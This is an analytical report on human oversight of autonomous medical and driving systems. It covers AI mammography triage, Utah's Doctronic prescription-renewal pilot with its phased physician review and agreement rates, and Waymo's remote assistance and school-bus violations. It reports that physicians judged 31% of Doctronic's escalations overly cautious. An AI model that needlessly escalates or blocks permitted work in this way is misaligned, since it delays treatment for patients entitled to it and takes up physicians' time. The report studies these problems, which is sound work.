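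The cancer detection rate, one of the figures ATMON tracks, is a poor indicator of missed cancers. In the German study, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 exams tagged normal, or about four per site over nearly 20 months. An average site found about 240 cancers in that time, and chance alone could easily shift that count by 15 in either direction. If the software began to miss twice as many cancers, it would miss about four more per site, far too few to notice. A sudden change in the share of exams cleared would reveal some faults much sooner.

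A single site would learn little by having radiologists reread a random sample of cleared exams, because only about 1 in 5,800 contained a cancer they could find. An audit shared across sites would be more useful. Vara's software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany, so such an audit could measure even a rare error within a reasonable time.

### What the German study did not test

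Vara's press release presents the German study as important evidence for the certification, and MedTech Dive reports that the company funded the study. The Next Web points out that the study tested a different mode than the one certified. Two radiologists read every exam, and Eisemann and colleagues only calculated afterwards what would have happened if radiologists had skipped the tagged exams.

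The higher cancer detection in that calculation came from the safety-net alerts, which had led to 204 more cancers being detected, while skipping the tagged exams would have missed 20. A programme can use the alerts while its radiologists still read every exam. Letting the AI decide alone offers less work and fewer false alarms. In the calculation, it made the recall rate 15.0% lower than without AI, compared with 2.5% lower when radiologists read every exam.

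The calculation also assumes that two radiologists would read each remaining exam, as in the study, but the new certificate requires only one. Vara's software was already certified as an independent second reader, so a programme could in principle have one radiologist and the AI read the harder exams and leave the rest to the AI alone. The German study did not test that combination.

The calculation counted a cancer as missed by the software only if a radiologist had found it. Cancers that the software and both radiologists overlooked appear later, between screening rounds, as interval cancers, and Eisemann and colleagues needed another two to three years of follow-up to count them. Letting the software decide alone would not add to these misses, since the radiologists overlooked the cancers too, but until they are counted nobody knows how often a "normal" result is correct. The problem is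 common in this field. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviewed six studies with error rates and found that two had counted only cancers detected at screening, which can make a miss rate look lower than it is.

The number of cancers at stake may also be higher than 20. Among exams tagged normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI-supported group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the other group. If the tag made radiologists less careful, they would have overlooked some cancers that the software had also missed. But these rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, so chance could explain much of the difference. Exams were also not randomly assigned to the groups, because radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI.

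### New patients and harder lists

A cut-off that works for one population may not work for another. The German study covered women aged 50 to 69, but recent guidelines also recommend screening women in their forties and early seventies. Younger women are more likely to be at their first screening, with no earlier images for the software to compare. First screenings are also harder for radiologists, who recalled about 95 women per 1,000 at first screenings in the study and 26 per 1,000 at later ones. Vara lists changing populations among the reasons accuracy can drift. Before a programme extends autonomous clearing to a new age group, someone has to measure the software's errors in that group, ideally while radiologists are still reading the images.

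Radiologists in the AI-supported group spent an average of 39 seconds on an exam tagged normal and 67 seconds on each of the others, so removing the 57% of exams tagged normal would save only about 43% of their reading time. The remaining exams would include few easy cases, which might reduce the vigilance problem Bainbridge described, but might also tire radiologists or gradually change their idea of what a normal breast looks like. The German study doesn't show which of these would happen, because its radiologists still saw the normal exams. Researchers have reported skill loss among endoscopists who work with AI, but the same may not happen to radiologists who still read the difficult images.

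### Normal chest X-rays and the shared reasoning

Before Vara, the company Oxipit won European approval for ChestLink, software that reports normal chest X-rays alone. *AI Enters the Radiology Department* describes how Oxipit first runs a clinic's own X-rays through the software to find what share it can recognise as normal with high certainty, then evaluates it in use before letting it work alone. This is a staged release like Utah's. Oxipit tested ChestLink for a year on 500,000 images. ChestLink has a broader task than Vara's software, because a normal chest X-ray must be free of every abnormality, not only cancer. US rules for ordinary triage software are stricter. According to Innolitics' *Radify Triage*, such software may move an urgent chest X-ray up the queue but may not remove any case from it.

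The arguments for all three systems are similar. The software answers one limited question, a person gets the unclear cases, and researchers measure how often the software is wrong about the rest. IDx-DR has the best evidence on error rates, because novice operators tested it in the kind of clinic and mode of use that the FDA then authorised. Vara has data on far more patients, but from a different mode of use.

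Sending unclear cases to a person protects patients only when the software flags the case as unclear. If it gives a wrong answer with high confidence, nobody reviews that answer at the time, and a patient without symptoms has no reason to ask for a second opinion. The harm then depends on how far the disease progresses before the next test. The case for letting software decide alone is therefore stronger in retinopathy screening, which is repeated yearly and has a good record on severe disease, than in mammography, where a missed tumour may grow until the next round.

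### Who answers for a wrong result

The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for the device by contract, in place of the clinicians who use it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional. It suits an autonomous device because the doctor who orders the test does not interpret the image and so has little chance of catching a mistake. It probably also helps sales, since clinics might hesitate to buy a device if they had to answer for its errors. In *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*, Digital Diagnostics welcomed an American Medical Association policy that, by the company's account, links autonomy to responsibility for liability. The case for the maker's liability is weaker when the clinic causes the error by using an unapproved camera, testing a patient outside the permitted group or failing to pass on a referral, because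 the maker could do little to prevent such mistakes.

Generative AI, which can produce open-ended text instead of choosing between two results, makes responsibility harder to divide. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it, and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It said these devices may bring risks that earlier AI devices did not. Abràmoff and colleagues could test IDx-DR by comparing its single yes-or-no answer with an expert grading. Anyone designing a competence test for a generative device would first have to decide which tasks it covers, how to mark a partly right answer, and how much the answer may change when a user rewords the question.

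Many groups representing doctors and hospitals responded to the paper. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that these companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for oversight based on risk.

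The groups' argument is strongest for faults that only the developer can find, such as gaps in the training data or the side effects of an update. It is weaker when a doctor reads the output, has information about the patient that the software lacks, and makes the final decision. Making the developer liable for everything would give that doctor less reason to check the output, while making the doctor liable for everything would give the developer less reason to fix errors that no doctor could detect. IDx-DR avoids this conflict because no doctor has to approve its reading. The conflict remains when a generative tool drafts a diagnosis for a doctor to sign, and the doctor may end up liable for a decision that the software largely made.

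## AI prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to ask a generative AI chatbot from the company Doctronic to renew a prescription they already have. The chatbot drafts the decision for a doctor to sign. The state plans to phase out the doctor's prior approval if the results are good enough.

### The rules Utah set aside

American law lets only licensed professionals prescribe. In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend a state rule for a limited time so that a company can test an AI product. The Office needs the consent of the agency that enforces the rule, which for prescription renewals is the Division of Professional Licensing, the agency that licenses the state's doctors.

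The parties signed the 12-month contract in October 2025, and the state published it as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The contract lets the software authorise renewals without the Division treating this as unlawful practice. The Division also agreed not to discipline a doctor who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue. These waivers cover only state rules, but the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

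### From a photo of the bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose a woman has no refills left for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She opens a free account, proves her identity through an outside verification company and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, dose and patient's name from the photo, and rejects the request if the name doesn't match her verified identity. It looks up her prescription history in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If she has a newer prescription at a different dose, the software sends the case to a physician.

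Next, the chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether she has had the blood tests she was due. It also asks about side effects, allergies and new illnesses, and checks her other medicines and supplements for harmful interactions. If everything fits clinical guidelines, the software recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It escalates complicated cases, conflicting information and safety concerns to a physician, and she can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, gives the price as $4.

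The software may not start a new drug or change a dose. The contract listed 192 drugs the software could renew, including common treatments for diabetes, depression and high blood pressure. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the Office, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

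### Three phases of physician review

In phase one (augmentation), a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three, physicians review only a monthly sample, along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases. Full autonomy therefore begins in phase two, although a pharmacist still has to dispense the drug.

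The contract lists the measures that Doctronic must report, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no threshold for moving to the next stage. Utah's later agreements with Legion Health and Nolla Health do set thresholds. Legion, a virtual psychiatric clinic, plans to renew some psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients, and Nolla treats acne. The Utah Department of Commerce published Legion's thresholds, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives Nolla's.

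| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve every case first | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | 10% a month |
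| Agreement needed to leave the first phase | No number | Over 98% | 95% |
| Agreement needed to leave the second phase | No number | Over 99% | 95% |

The contract requires physicians to review every case in Doctronic's second phase and allows sampling only in phase three, but press accounts differ from it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, and Dinsmore's account also goes straight from physician approval to a sample of about 10%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists later changes to the contract, but not a switch to sampling in phase two.

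The same list explains why some accounts apply the figure of 250 to each drug class. Doctronic originally needed 250 cases in total, but it now needs 250 in each medication group before that group can advance, and the Office must approve the move. This prevents the company from qualifying to renew blood thinners based on its record with allergy tablets. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advances.

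According to the latest accounts, Doctronic is still in phase one. Fierce Healthcare reported this seven months after the launch, when co-founder Matt Pavelle said there were still "doctors in the loop". Many headlines nevertheless implied that doctors were no longer involved. The state's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), called the AI "autonomous". In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) described a chatbot renewing prescriptions without a doctor. Physicians were approving every renewal when both were published. The contract's initial term ended in October 2026, and any continuation requires a new decision by the Office.

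The physicians' job changes with each phase. In phase one, a physician who finds a mistake can withhold the prescription. In phase two, the physician may have to reach a patient who is already taking the pills. In phase three, reviewers will never see most mistakes. If 1 in 1,000 renewals were harmful and the software issued 1,000 a month, a 10% sample would include a harmful one about once every ten months. The contract requires Doctronic's physicians to have specific training in the programme but does not say what they must learn.

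### What 91% agreement measures

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For the other 9%, the first physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. The software escalated the remaining 28% of all cases, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

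Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases. For example, if there had been 250 requests, the software would have recommended 180 renewals. First reviewers would have questioned about 16 of those, and about five would have had neither reviewer's approval. With a sample that size, the true agreement rate could be from about 86% to 94%.

The 97% figure also favors the software, because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. The choice of figure could decide whether a system advances, since 97% would pass the threshold Utah later set for Nolla and 91% would fail it. Neither would meet the threshold for Legion.

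The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so their employer had an interest in the result. Automation bias may also have raised the agreement rate. Utah officials told the medical board in a presentation, *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This comparison is useful because doctors often differ on borderline cases, but it does not show that either the doctors or the software were right.

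Reviewers can agree with the AI even when the patient has a bad outcome, because they judge the information that the AI has gathered. Suppose the woman taking lisinopril has developed kidney disease without knowing it. She answers every question honestly, the software recommends renewal, and the physician reads the same answers and agrees. The case counts as a success even if the drug later harms her. Someone would have to check her later blood tests, hospital admissions or appointments to detect the harm. The American College of Physicians warned that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe for independent use.

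About three months after launch, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the cases in which its physicians and software disagreed as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. So it will learn much of what it wants to know about benefits only after physicians stop approving renewals in advance.

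Unnecessary escalations delay treatment and take physicians' time. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. But the additional approvals would come from cases the software now escalates as uncertain, where mistakes may be more common. The existing agreement rate would not cover those cases, so physicians would need to measure it again after any such change.

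### The medical board asks for a suspension

The state's medical licensing board heard about the programme only after it went live. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer works. Patients who miss that reassessment may stay on poor treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the board.

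The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the Division and the Office replied that the programme already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the AI was required to do the kind of reassessment the board described, and that the Office could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

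Their main reason for refusing applies only during phase one. Once the software sends renewals directly to pharmacies, the state will need evidence that its questions work as well as a physician's judgement. The board's case also has a weakness, because the board compares the software with a careful reassessment that many patients do not receive. The Office points out that clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. A fair test would compare patients who use Doctronic with similar patients who renew in the usual way, but the contract does not provide for one.

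Such a comparison would also have to count the harm from missed treatment. The Office cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription. The pilot will reduce that harm only if it reaches people who would otherwise go without their medicine.

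The board and the Office have since formed a joint working group. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme.

### Missing records

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full health record before renewing any prescription. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed, but a full record can also show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug.

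The memorandum points out that other prescribers often work without full records. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. It concedes that the comparison is incomplete because a pharmacist talks to the patient in person, and because past records are most useful for patients with long-term illnesses, such as Doctronic's.

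Requiring the record would exclude many people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The Office instead recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline. This preserves access, but the software will have the least information about the patients who decline.

The Office defended this choice partly by arguing that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. Yet the same memorandum proposes laboratory tests and physician visits for several drugs on the list, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. Those rules would protect these patients better than an optional record, but they also show that the original list included drugs that need monitoring.

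### Whose name is on the prescription

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. It now says companies in its prescribing pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either insure against it or cover the cost themselves.

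Every renewal also carries a licensed physician's name. The Office presents this as proof that a practitioner is accountable for each order, and says that physicians' licensing standards are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the contract, in which the Division agreed not to discipline a doctor for being the named prescriber. From phase two, the software can send a renewal before that doctor has seen it. A patient would then know whom to pursue, but the name would be poor evidence that a doctor had judged the case.

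### Independent review and first prescriptions for acne

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in JAMA Health Forum, credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards. The analysis also criticised the limited evidence before launch and called for independent evaluation, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. In its proposal, Doctronic had relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. Pavelle and Oskowitz co-wrote that study, which covered urgent care, a different task from renewing long-term medication. The Office has since begun an independent review of the pilot, and outside evaluators will vet new proposals.

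Utah expanded the programme before that review. In October 2026 it authorised Nolla Health's software to issue first prescriptions for acne, a task that requires diagnosing the patient as well as checking existing treatment. Patients complete a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The software can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin. It must block or escalate requests from anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

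Nolla's terms address several of the objections to Doctronic's terms. Two physicians independently review each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions, which also shows how often physicians disagree with each other. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical or medical harm from the software's output. After a severe adverse event, physicians must go back to approving every prescription in advance.

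Nolla also needs a record of no serious adverse events to advance. Acne creams are a sensible place to test this rule, because a patient can usually stop using one before it does lasting harm. The rule would be weak for riskier drugs, because even if none of the 600 patients in the first two stages had a serious reaction, the true rate of such reactions could be as high as 1 in 200.

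## Driverless taxis and their remote staff

A doctor can take minutes to check one of Doctronic's renewals, but a person supervising a self-driving car may have two seconds to prevent a crash. Uber's test cars depended on such a person in 2018. Waymo, a driverless taxi company that began as a Google project, leaves the driver's seat empty, and its cars must reach a safe stop by themselves. Remote staff still help by answering questions, but they do not drive the cars.

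### Who is the fallback

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by level. The highest, level 5, is for a car that could drive itself in all conditions, and no such car exists yet. The lower levels differ mainly in who has to act when something goes wrong.

| Level | What the car does | The fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | The driver, who must watch the road all the time |
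| 3 | Drives without constant supervision in stated conditions | The driver, who must take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its operating limits | The car, which must reach a safe stop without help |

Level 2, or partial automation, has the weakness that Bainbridge described. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), monotony wears down drivers' attention, and many drivers trust the system too much. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined crashes involving partial automation. Its March 2026 report listed limited driver monitoring and insufficient federal oversight among the safety issues.

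### Six seconds in Tempe

Like a level 4 car, Uber's test car did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped, but it left emergencies to an operator in the driver's seat. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, it killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

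| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches its label between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle; still predicts no collision | Still looking down |
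| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in its lane; plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

The software detected the woman early but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path.

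Uber had added the one-second delay because a false alarm might make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began, so she had to notice the danger herself. After the delay, the car would brake firmly only if that could prevent the collision entirely, and by then it was too late to prevent it.

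Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into this model, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

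More training would probably not have helped the operator, who was not watching the road. She had completed a three-week course, which included practice with dummy pedestrians, and had supervised the car on this route 73 times. The NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge about the system as a factor and described her distraction as a typical effect of complacency.

Uber's managers could have discovered this from a camera that faced the operator, but they rarely checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. They knew of the risk because earlier checks had caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rule. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and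 supervision, and Arizona's insufficient oversight, among the contributing factors.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 at no more than 25 mph. It had restored the second operator, removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, and reported the lapse to a supervisor. The chime and the braking are probably better protection than the second operator, given the evidence that people who share a monitoring task each do less of it.

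### Before Waymo removes the driver

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles and the states regulate their use on the road. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had no safety standards for automated driving systems, and that Arizona did not vet companies' plans before they started testing. Where there are so few rules, safety depends heavily on what a company requires of itself before it removes the driver.

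Waymo's cars operate only in set areas and conditions. They were in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In a new city, Waymo starts with specialists at the wheel, then offers driverless rides to employees and later to the public, according to WSOC-TV's *Specialists behind the wheel as Waymo tests driverless tech in Charlotte* (2026).

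Before releasing a new version of its driving system, Waymo tests it against acceptance criteria and prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo's simulations include reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Another test compares the software's collision avoidance with that of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, which is a higher standard than the average driver's performance. The main limitation is that Waymo itself decides whether the system is ready.

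### What 271 million miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where they drive most.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
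|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%. Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and the latest paper Waymo cites covers 56.7 million miles.

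IIHS, an insurer-funded research group, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The difference in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

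Both comparisons have to allow for different reporting rules. Drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report all of its own. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. IIHS instead removed minor incidents from the companies' reports. Its researchers judged that people would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined, so their result depends partly on that judgement.

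Differences in roads and vehicles are also hard to adjust for. Waymo's weighting accounts for busier neighbourhoods but not for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. Its cars are newer than most. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested the effect of vehicle age over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so vehicle age seems to explain little of the difference.

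The human figures also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate a reliable crash rate for them. Strong evidence shows that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on these streets, but it does not show that they would pass Zerilli and colleagues' proposed comparison with a proficient human.

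Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to support a conclusion about deaths, so it does not report them separately. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving. At that rate, which includes freeways and rural roads, three or four people would die over the distance Waymo has driven, so one or two deaths more or fewer would greatly change the result.

### How a car asks for help

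The crash record reflects how the cars and their remote staff perform together. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the safety of this combination is what matters. He also calls the staff "remote drivers", a description Waymo rejects.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Interiano (2026) replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's staff can only advise its driverless trucks, which must stay safe even if nobody answers. In Waymo's reply, head of operations Ryan McNamara described a similar arrangement in more detail.

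When roadworks block part of a street and a Waymo car's software classifies the scene as ambiguous, the car requests help, even if it could proceed without an answer. The request goes to an available staff member, called an agent, whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. The agent has not been watching the car and has to understand the scene from what the car sends. At Zoox, a rival company, agents can see and hear what the car's sensors detect and see its planned actions.

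The agent may answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around the obstacle. Simpler questions include whether anyone is in the car and whether it is clean. Meanwhile, the car keeps control of the steering, brakes and speed, and in most cases resolves the question before the agent replies. The software checks any advice against the car's current surroundings and can delay or reject it. In one case, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

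The car has to avoid collisions alone because an exchange with remote staff takes seconds on average, which is too slow. If it loses the connection, it looks for a safe place to pull over. In this limited form of escalation, the car sends questions to staff but always does the driving itself.

Waymo has one tool that comes closer to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane on a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Waymo said in February that it had never used this outside training. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

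### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice not control*. About half of its remote staff work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help, but Waymo's other figures put an upper limit on how much time its staff could spend helping. In a week, 70 people working without a break would provide about 42 million seconds of attention. The cars drive more than 4 million miles in that time, so agents can spend an average of at most about 10 seconds on each mile, which takes three minutes to drive at 20 mph. People therefore cannot secretly be doing most of the driving, although the cars could still need brief help often.

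Waymo requires agents to have a driving licence and at least five years without violations. Agents study how the driving system works, shadow colleagues and practise on recordings of real events, then take a separate test for each type of request. They must recertify every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and has to retrain before returning to work. Only senior staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex emergencies.

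Most of these rules are Waymo's own. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, and the senator has called for some, as Axios reports in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). California has training requirements, which Zoox says it follows. An industry group published voluntary guidance in 2023, and the certification company TÜV SÜD confirmed in 2025 that Waymo's practices matched it.

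In his report, Markey criticises Waymo for using overseas agents, who have slower connections and do not need a US driving licence. A signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an overseas agent, compared with 150 for an agent in the United States. The extra 100 milliseconds matters little, because agents do not drive the car and their exchanges with it last several seconds. The objection about licences is more serious, because an agent may need to know American traffic law to give the right answer. Waymo trains its overseas agents in local road rules, but a US licence would provide independent evidence that they know them.

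### When many cars ask at once

A small staff can support a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The requests came in faster than staff could answer, and some cars stood still in the road.

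To see how such a queue forms, suppose 500 cars each reach a dark junction after every minute of driving and ask for help, and each answer takes an agent 20 seconds. Seventy agents can answer 210 requests a minute, so at any moment about 210 cars would be moving and the other 290 would be stopped. The real shortage could be worse, because some agents would be busy with cars in other cities or lack certification for the task.

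Waymo can move work between its centres if one fails, but this does not add staff during a surge. Its cars' usual fallback is to stop, which may cause little trouble when one car does it, but hundreds of stopped cars could block streets that fire engines need. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and, if necessary, brings in more staff or reduces the number of cars available. Limiting the fleet to what the staff can support in an emergency would make service less convenient, but it would avoid relying on help that may not come in time.

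### The school bus failures

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus is picking up or dropping off children. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus. Federal regulators opened an investigation the following month (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*).

Waymo updated its software, but in November the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more cases of its cars illegally passing stopped school buses, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo said a software fault had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software again. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports at least 19 violations in Austin, some of them after the recall.

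One of the later cases was partly a human mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, before any other vehicle did. Other drivers then began to pass the bus. The car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

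Waymo had told Markey that its cars can reject unsafe advice. This ability protects against a suggested path that would hit something the car can detect, but here the agent gave the car false information about the bus. In the earlier formula for human review, this is a case of a person wrongly reversing a correct output. The agent was in the United States, so overseas staffing did not cause the error.

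One possible correction is to let an agent's answer keep a car stopped at a school bus, but not release the car until it detects that the bus's lights are off and its stop arms are in. Some cars would then wait longer than necessary but, as with the New Zealand injury claims, this would make the less harmful mistake more likely to prevent the worse one. Waymo could also require a second agent to confirm the answer before the car moves.

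On 25 March, another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin, as Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports. Waymo's crash statistics don't include violations that ended without a collision, so regulators need separate records of traffic offences to find this kind of fault. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not fully solve the problem, and expects NTSB to publish its final report in 12 to 24 months.

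## Aircraft systems that take control from the pilot

Waymo's software may reject advice from the company's remote staff. Some aircraft systems go further and move the controls while a pilot is flying. One such system, in the F-16 fighter, has saved at least a dozen pilots. Another, in the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Both systems follow fixed rules and are not AI.

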